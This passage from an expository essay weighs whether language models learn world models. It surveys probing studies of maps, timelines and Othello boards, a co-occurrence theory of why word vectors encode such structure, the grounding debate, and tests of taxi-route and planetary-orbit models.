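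Static word vectors recover a good part of the structure of place, date, pain and emotion, even though these have little to do with one another. Surface statistics can therefore produce several unrelated structures in one representation, at least in a coarse form. Anyone arguing from many structures to a world model would need to show that the extra precision of language models is hard to get from word associations.

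### What the language model adds

Most of the language model's advantage arises in its layers, where the network combines the tokens of a name. The vectors that Llama-2 assigns to tokens before any processing, averaged over each name, gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static embeddings. Having more numbers does not by itself explain the advantage either, since reducing Llama-2's 4,096 numbers to the 300 directions of greatest variation lowered R² for coordinates only slightly, from 0.88 to about 0.86. The layers' contribution bears on whether the map is *learned* in the sense defined earlier, because a linear function of the averaged input recovers much less of the map than a linear function of the activations does.

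Barenholtz considers two explanations of this advantage. The network might encode the same sort of associations as static vectors, only better. It trains on far more text and works out from context which person or place a name refers to, so it could gather the right associations for each. Or it might have something of a different kind, such as a map. He says that his comparisons cannot fully separate these explanations. (In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* he goes further and argues that language models produce coherent language without any grounding in external reality, but the reanalysis does not depend on this.)

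Some researchers still treat successful decoding as evidence of grounding. Feuerstein and colleagues describe their recovered orderings as another indication of the "coherent and grounded representations" that Gurnee and Tegmark had proposed. They mention that earlier researchers recovered relative coordinates from co-occurrence statistics, but say that work aimed to evaluate word embeddings. Their control with randomly chosen texts can rule out chance as the explanation, but not vocabulary. One of their datasets consists of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and a reader could date most of them fairly well from their topics.

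Barenholtz states the main limits of his reanalysis. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage because someone has already matched each name to the right article, while a language model has to work out the referent by itself. They also come from Wikipedia, which is where Gurnee and Tegmark got their places and people. And because Wikipedia2Vec uses the links between articles as well as their words, its vectors contain some structure that plain text does not. He therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations *can* support this much decoding, not as an equal competitor to the transformer. Averaged word vectors, by contrast, probably understate what associations can do, because they ignore word order and mix up the different senses of a word.

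The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, although the best published map came from a model ten times as large. A bigger model might order places within countries better, or still work when a continent is missing. His comparison also covers only two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets and leaves out their work on single neurons. A static embedding could not have served as a baseline for the neuron experiments, because it produces no output that could change.

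## Why would text yield maps, calendars and timelines together?

Karkada and colleagues attribute the rough map and timeline in static word vectors to one regularity of language. Words for nearby places or times occur together more often than words for distant ones, and the size of this effect depends approximately on distance alone. They derive the circle of months, a curve of historical years and a map from this regularity, then compare the results with real word vectors and a language model's activations.

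### From counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. Karkada and colleagues used the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, which left them with a text of 2.72 billion words. They counted how often each pair of words occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared the result with chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

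The numerator is the difference between how often the two words occur together and how often they would by chance. The denominator is the average of those two frequencies. Every entry lies between −2 and 2 and is very close to the logarithm given earlier. For words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance, the entry is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69.

The strongest patterns in this table, which an embedding keeps, are its leading *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one for each word, that the table reproduces. To check a list, take one word's row, multiply each entry by the score of the word in that column, and add up the products. If this gives every word its old score times the same constant, the list is an eigenvector. The constant is its *eigenvalue*, and a larger eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for more of the table. In earlier work, Karkada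 and others showed that word2vec's training comes close to finding the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Word *i*'s vector then has the entries

$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu} \sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|} ,$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the word's score in pattern μ, scaled so that the squares of all the scores add up to 1, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. Anyone who knows the table's eigenvectors can therefore predict how the word vectors will be arranged without training anything.

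### Four seasons in a circle

An invented table of seasons shows how such counts can produce an arrangement. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. By the formula above, these pairs occur together 3, 1.5 and about 1.1 times as often as they would by chance.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
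| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted one place to the right. This is what Karkada and colleagues mean by *translation symmetry*: an entry depends on how far apart two seasons are and not on which seasons they are. The table has four eigenvectors:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
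|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

For the second one, winter's row gives 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9 and spring's gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0, so the table returns the same scores multiplied by 0.9.

The first pattern has the same score for every season, so it disappears when we centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are then the strongest. To turn their scores into coordinates, we divide by √2, so that the squares of each pattern's scores add up to 1, and multiply by √0.9. This puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.67 in the order of the year. The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn, which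 bends the circle into a saddle shape. Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle in the vectors for months.

The exact values matter little. If the three values are *a*, *b* and *c*, the circle's two patterns each have eigenvalue *a* − *c*, and the alternating pattern has *a* − 2*b* + *c*. The circle is stronger whenever *b* is greater than *c*, meaning that neighbouring seasons occur together more than opposite ones. If *b* and *c* were equal, all three eigenvalues would be the same, and the seasons would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far apart. The vectors would then distinguish the four seasons without putting them in any order.

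### Calendars, timelines and maps

With twelve months instead of four seasons, the patterns are waves around the year. The strongest pair rises and falls once a year, the next pair twice, and so on. Karkada and colleagues prove that this holds for any evenly spaced words on a closed loop if their co-occurrence depends only on distance. In Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The only clear exception is a month's entry with itself, which does not affect the order of the patterns, as *a* did not in the example. If the whole year has length 2 and σ measures how slowly the entries fall off, the size of the *n*-th wave is proportional to

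$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}} .$$

Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones. A plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle, and the weaker directions add ripples to it. The researchers estimated σ from the word counts, not from the vectors, so the vectors might not have matched the theory. They also repeated the analysis with all 365 dates, treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words, and again found the predicted curves.

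Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. In the strongest pattern, early and late years have scores of opposite sign. In the second strongest, years at the two ends have similar scores and years in the middle have different ones. Plotted against each other, the two patterns form a horseshoe. The vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow this curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has many articles about those wars, so how often the years around them appear together differs slightly from what their distance in time would predict.

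For places, the waves run across a two-dimensional map, which gives a curved sheet instead of a curved line. The American states are not evenly spaced, so the waves have no exact formula. Karkada and colleagues therefore built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous states, in which each entry depended only on the distance between two states, and calculated its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the country. They found similar patterns in word vectors, in a model that computes vectors for whole texts, and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

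The evidence for maps is weaker than for calendars and timelines. The researchers chose the table's two constants by eye, although they say other choices make little difference. They also compared the patterns by eye. They left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The vectors for states also clearly contain information besides geography.

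### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

A linear probe has to turn these waves into a number such as a year or a latitude. This is possible because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a coordinate *x* that runs from −1 to 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left( \sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2} \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3} \sin 3\pi x - \dots \right) .$$

A linear probe computes exactly this sort of weighted sum. For many evenly spaced words on a loop, the error formula of Karkada and colleagues implies that the *m* slowest waves give

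$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \sum_{n=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n^2} .$$

One wave gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76, five give 0.89 and ten give 0.94. Maps need more components, because a wave can run in any direction across them. To halve the unexplained variance, a probe needs about twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map.

This may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could order names from a few principal components but needed many more to predict degrees or years accurately. If the wave theory is right, the first few components contain only an approximate position, and the faster waves add the detail.

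Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. The test error peaked when there were as many components as training years, which is a familiar sign of overfitting. A penalty on large weights removed the peak.

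### The circle without the months' own co-occurrences

The circle of months appears even without the co-occurrence data from sentences that mention several months, such as lists of them in order. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting $P_{ij}$ equal to $P_i P_j$ for every pair of months, as if "December" and "January" occurred together only by chance. This makes the table entry for each pair zero. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers each, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They excluded "May" when choosing the directions for the plot, because its other meaning distorts its vector.) The similarities between the new vectors also came close to the co-occurrences they had removed.

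The information had come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable *t*, the time of year. Each word *i* has its own centre $t_i$ in the year, and its probability depends on how far *t* is from that centre:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big) ,$$

where *g* is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. Suppose that two words are independent once the time of year is given. Averaging over the year then gives

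$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big) ,$$

where *K* measures how far the seasons of the two words overlap. It depends only on the interval between them. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming therefore follows from the latent variable.

The example of the four seasons shows why removing a few entries does so little. Give each season some helper words, such as "ski" for winter, and let every helper have the same entries as the name of its season. Then set all the entries between the four season names to zero and keep only the three strongest patterns. The season names still form a circle in the right order, though a slightly smaller one:

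| Helper words per season | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| (before the removal) | 0.67 |

Some weak patterns reflect the removal, but the compression discards them. Karkada and colleagues argue more generally that the seasonal patterns grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, while the removal always changes the same 144 entries, so its effect on the leading patterns becomes negligible in a large vocabulary.

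The researchers checked this explanation with a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months formed a circle even when all the entries between months were set to zero. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words for their strong association with one part of the year, which may have made success more likely. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

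### From word vectors to language models

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings, where the effect of training is simple enough to calculate. Their evidence for language models is that the shapes match those in word embeddings. Gemma's activations for the months form a circle, and those for historical years form an open curve.

However, Gemma processes each digit of a year separately, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations for a reason unrelated to their distance in time. The word "May" by itself is also out of place in the circle of months at every layer. After the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. A theory of fixed vectors cannot explain this shift, which Karkada and colleagues identify as a problem for later work.

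The researchers think that language models build their context-dependent representations on top of simple word statistics, and they cite research in which networks learned pairwise correlations before more complicated ones. This is plausible, but the matching shapes don't establish it, because a network with a real model of the year would presumably also arrange the months in a circle. The removal experiment changed only the table behind the word vectors. It would be better evidence if someone repeated it on a language model's training text.

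Even for word vectors, the theory is an approximation. Its simplest version assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. The theory therefore predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

### How a shared mechanism weakens the argument

The calendar, the timeline and the map depend on different latent variables (the season, the year and the place), but they arise through the same mechanism. Words that are close on some scale tend to occur together, and compressing the co-occurrences recovers the scale. Karkada and colleagues mention that researchers have also found such shapes for colour, temperature and age.

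The mechanism also explains why several structures fit into one vector. In an extended model, Karkada and colleagues let a word's co-occurrences depend on its season and, independently, on yes-or-no attributes such as gender. The two influences multiply the probabilities, so they add in the logarithms, and the seasonal and attribute patterns lie at right angles in the same embedding. If the same holds for place and date, word statistics alone would produce separate directions for a map and a timeline in one layer, and finding them is not evidence for a world model.

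Finding several structures together is therefore weaker evidence against the surface-statistics explanation than their variety suggests. The same regularity produces all of them, so once we have found one structure we should expect the others, whichever explanation is true. The surface-statistics explanation also does well by Whewell's second test, because it needs no new assumption for each structure.

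The theory of pairwise counts predicts a structure only where word use follows some underlying scale, so it would not predict that a network arranges countries by their numeric ISO codes. It also does not explain why Llama-2 locates places much more accurately than static vectors do. It does explain the rough form of several structures at once, and most arguments based on the variety of these structures rely on no more than that.

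### Is the latent variable part of the world?

Defenders of world models can reasonably reply that *t* in the equations above is the time of year, which is a feature of the world and not of language. The words depend on it because people ski in winter and then write about it. The embedding is not given *t* and has to recover it from its effects on thousands of words, much as a scientist infers a hidden cause from many observations. Recovering the season or the location from text might therefore be a way of modelling the world. Karkada and colleagues do not present their theory as an argument against this view, and they write that language models evidently "develop a form of perceptual grounding", for instance by arranging hues in a colour wheel, although they are trained only on text.

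In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call a similar idea "grounding from structure". In some domains, the relations between things largely determine what the things are. For example, red is more similar to orange than to green, and east is the opposite of west. If the way people use the words preserves some of these relations, a model that learns from co-occurrence should acquire vectors whose arrangement can be mapped onto the domain. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer this as a hypothesis and support it with the experiments on cities, directions and colours described above. They expect the match to be approximate and limited to some domains. The theory of translation symmetry, which also relies on the fact that co-occurrence reflects how things are arranged in the world, now gives a reason why their hypothesis would be true.

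"The Vector Grounding Problem", by Coelho Mollo and Millière, examines whether a language model's vectors are about anything beyond text, or have meaning only because people interpret the output. The problem comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether someone who knows no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses in which people call a representation "grounded", and argue that the relevant one is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

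One argument that text differs less from other training data than it seems to uses a thought experiment. Millions of people have implants that record everything they see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The recordings would be far richer than text and much closer to the world, but the network would still learn only from records of other people's dealings with the world, so it would differ from a language model only in degree. Similarly, if inheriting a structure such as a map from the data ruled out a world model, a robot vacuum cleaner that gets its floor plan from camera images could not have one either.

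### Whether inherited structure is enough

A matching arrangement does not by itself determine what a representation is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point against the view that relations among words could be enough for meaning. Indefinitely many systems of representations are internally consistent, so something has to connect at least part of a system with our world. For example, if neighbouring compass points occur together more often than opposite ones, north, east, south and west will form the same circle as the seasons. The geometry alone does not determine that one circle is about time and the other about direction.

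Carrying information is not enough for representation either. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most theories of representation therefore add a condition about history. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges because evolution selected them for doing so. Responding to edges is therefore their function, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

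In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply both conditions to language models. Text "bears the world's imprint" because people who live in the world produce it, so a model trained on text can carry information about the world. Their most straightforward case for the condition about history is *fine-tuning*, the further training that developers use to make chatbots more helpful and accurate. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training can favour internal states *because* they carry correct information about the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough by itself in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a network predict the next move.

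A map is a harder case than a board. Training on text favours whatever helps to predict the next word. Knowing roughly where Oslo is may help, but so may associating "Oslo" with "fjord", which is just as useful if nothing in the network is arranged by latitude. So it is unclear whether training selected the map for its information about places or the map is a by-product of many useful associations. Word2vec raises the same question, since its training also favours vectors that predict neighbouring words. If prediction is enough for grounding in a language model, we would need a reason why it isn't enough in word2vec.

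Not everyone accepts the account. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved. A reader commenting on the blog post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection doesn't apply, because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how such a model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states people also adjust until they guide successful behaviour. One could answer that the controller has a very simple representation too, but this makes grounding a rather easy standard to meet.

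Li and colleagues require a world model to be *learned*, which raises a different objection, that a network may deserve little credit for a model its data already contain. Besides word co-occurrence, they give an example from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Suppose a system has *n* changing quantities and someone records a single number at each step. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. For a pendulum, whose state consists of a position and a speed, five readings are enough. A network that learns to predict the next reading may therefore have activations that mirror the hidden system, but this would be less of a feat of learning than it looks, because the successive readings already contain a copy of that system.

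Whether the objection applies to language models depends on what we count as the data. If the data are a single input, such as the name "Oslo", the network has learned its map. That input contains neither the latitude nor the co-occurrence table, which summarises the whole body of text, so the network has to supply the latitude from its weights, where training has accumulated it from many separate passages. If the data are the whole body of text, however, an old, simple compression method already recovers a rough map, and we should credit the network only with what it adds. The second reading seems more relevant here, because the surface-statistics explanation rests on a claim about what the whole body of text contains.

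The variable a model recovers from text also follows what people write where that differs from the world. The curve of years has kinks at the world wars, although time did not pass differently then. The regressions on word vectors made a similar error when they put Nauru, a Pacific island, in the Indian Ocean. Someone defending the claim that the model has a world model can reasonably answer that a distorted map is still a map. But if recovering a distorted season or location from co-occurrence is enough for a world model, then word2vec has one too, and the decoded structures would give no reason to choose between the two explanations. The remaining disagreement is about whether a language model goes on to compute with the season or place it has recovered, which a static vector cannot do.

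## Do models also recover the dynamics behind their data?

*Dynamics* are the rules by which one state leads to the next, such as how a move changes an Othello board or how gravity bends a planet's path. A map of where things are or a timeline of their order doesn't determine what happens next. Since a static word vector cannot compute a next state, good evidence that a network has learned dynamics would support a world model in a way that another map would not.

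Evidence that a model has recovered the dynamics is also harder to get. Simple compression of text can recover a rough layout, but a rule of change has to give correct answers about states that never came up in training, and it should help with tasks the network wasn't trained on. Correct answers about familiar states are weaker evidence because the network may have memorised them, just as a commuter who has memorised her way to work may get lost when roadworks block her usual street.

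Nobody can write down the rule that generates ordinary text, so most of the experiments use small artificial worlds whose rules the researchers know exactly.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and later moves can flip them back, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on each square.

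Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on four-fifths of about 140,000 games from human championships, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only a sequence of arbitrary move labels, which did not indicate that squares such as B4 and C4 are adjacent. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% without training.

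A network might get such results by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that starts with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, from the training data. This excluded a quarter of the possible games. The retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. Some of the removed games lead to boards that other openings also reach, but the network had not been trained on those sequences of moves.

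Their probes for the board gave a puzzling result. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty did badly, while a nonlinear one did very well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the reason. They trained a linear probe to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

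| Probe | Squares correct at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Most common content for that square and move number | 61.8% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

"Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe that computes a weighted sum cannot convert it into a colour, because the answer would have to reverse at every move. Determining which moves are legal doesn't require the colour, since the rules are the same for both players.

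The linear result matters because a nonlinear probe can compute the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the activations might have held only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful probe could work out the board. The original study therefore did not impress her, but the linear probes did, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claim.

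Accuracy per square makes the probes look a little better than they are. If errors were spread at random over the 64 squares, 99.6% accuracy would mean that about a quarter of the decoded boards contain a mistake. Linear probes already decode about 91% of squares correctly from the output of the first of the eight layers, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that they work even on a network with a single layer. Presumably many squares are still empty or still have the colour of the disc first placed there, so information about who played where is enough to reconstruct the board fairly well.

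The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe reported a different board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. If the altered board had n legal moves, they took the network's n most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Changing the owner of one disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had shown that interventions work even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network then gives correct answers about states that its training data could not have contained, as one would expect if it computes its moves from the board. These results easily meet the causal condition, and the later experiments on mixtures of Othello variants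 relied on the same kind of intervention.

### One rule or many small ones

A network can represent the board without representing the rule that changes it. Nanda and colleagues did find a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, which represents the change itself. Subtracting that direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses it. But a person would update the board after every move, and an eight-layer network cannot carry out up to 60 updates in a row, so it has to get the current board in some other way.

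In 2024, a group of students in a training programme with Nanda examined how the network works out the state of the board. They conjectured, as Mitchell describes, that it combines many decision rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Another marks B4 as empty if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves. Individual rules can be wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

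Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty, and a move to any of them is likely to be legal, so a network can often predict legal moves without computing the full board. But changing the board represented in the network during end games changed the predicted moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

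Mitchell compares the collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which also gave mostly accurate predictions without a simple principle behind them. She expects that the rules could not be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. This seems a fair criticism of the network's dynamics, since Othello has one rule for flipping discs in every square and direction, and the network appears to have learned it as hundreds of local rules. It is a weaker criticism of the claim that the network has a world model in the minimal sense, because that definition requires only that the state is present and used, however the network computes it. Many parallel rules may also be the most efficient solution for a network that has only eight steps to reach an answer.

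Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision and high similarity between the board features of different models, and they consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. These results make it unlikely that the board was a peculiarity of one small network. They don't help decide between one rule and many, since seven transformers trained on the same games could all learn similar local rules.

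### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks a state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

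Telling two states apart may require looking several steps ahead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two distinct states of such a system, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from it. *Compression* measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. *Distinction* measures whether the continuations it allows differ in the right way after sequences that lead to different states.

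The researchers applied the tests to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They computed routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. They counted a continuation as allowed if the transformer gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

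| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But this network usually failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent.

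Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets where possible and added imaginary ones only when a route required them. The map for the random-walk network still contained streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. About a fifth of the routes used to draw it contained an illegal step. When the researchers introduced random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't fully explain the network's errors.

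These tests are somewhat unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes. A turn that leads away from the destination may be legal, but it never occurs in their data, so giving it a very low probability is correct prediction and doesn't show that the network failed to learn the street. Results also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run with the random-walk network, lowering it from 1% to one in a million raised compression from 0.46 to 0.99 but lowered recall for distinction from 1.00 to 0.11.

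Detours avoid most of this difficulty, because a driver with a street map can find a legal way on from any corner. At each step, with some fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
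|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed almost completely once one turn in ten was a detour. The random-walk network still performed well when half the turns were detours, so it learned more than its strange street map suggests.

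Othello shows the same contrast. When Vafa and colleagues tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-games model completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the championship model completed 5%. So the impressive results about the board come mainly from networks whose training data covered the possible states evenly. Human writing has a purpose, like championship games and taxi rides, which is some reason for caution about language models.

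Language models also did poorly on a test of this kind that used puzzles about seating three people according to a list of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time.

### A probe for inductive bias

A decoded state might still be of little use beyond the original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks learn new tasks, using a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network has a world model, it should generalise in ways that depend on the state of that world.

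The probe doesn't read activations. Researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*, and generate many small data sets in which the correct output depends only on the state. In Othello, for example, they give each board a random label of 0 or 1, so that all sequences of moves leading to the same board have the same label. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set *D* and record its outputs $m_D(x)$ on other inputs. One measure is the *inductive bias towards respecting state*,

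$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big) ,$$

which is high if inputs with the same state get the same output. The other is the *inductive bias towards distinguishing state*,

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big) ,$$

which is high if inputs with different states often get different outputs. A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly and doesn't distinguish states at all, so both measures are necessary. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

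They tried the method on Othello and on a simple world where an agent can move left, move right or stay put on a line of five positions. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Each pair of numbers is R-IB followed by D-IB.

| Network | Earlier training | Line of five positions | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
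| Transformer | none | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer | next-token prediction | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM | none | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM | next-token prediction | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

After training on Othello games, the transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating games with the same board alike, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards. Vafa and colleagues found that it distinguished boards less well when they had the same legal moves (a score of 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed), which likely explains this result. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the output was often a wrong board with the right legal moves. Training on next moves seems to favour only as much information about the board as predicting the next move requires.

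This is hard to reconcile with probes that recover 99% of the board, but the test itself may explain part of the difference. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two with nothing in common. A network with a perfect representation of the board would probably have similar activations for similar boards, and after 100 examples it would tend to give them the same label. That would lower D-IB, though it wouldn't explain the poor R-IB. On less arbitrary tasks, earlier training helped a great deal. After fine-tuning to report which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time if it had first trained on Othello games and 75.4% if it had not. Calling the board useless outside the original task would therefore be an overstatement.

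### Orbits without gravity

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position would score about 0.998, but the transformer's squared error was roughly 6,000 times smaller than the error of that baseline.

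In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. If the network had a model of this state, it should be able to learn a simple function of the state from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small data sets of such functions. The fine-tuned network gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

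They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger set of systems they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

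$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right) .$$

The formula on the left doesn't contain the distance, and the force it gives varies by less than a factor of two. For comparison, a simple method that predicted the force from the two most similar known states recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

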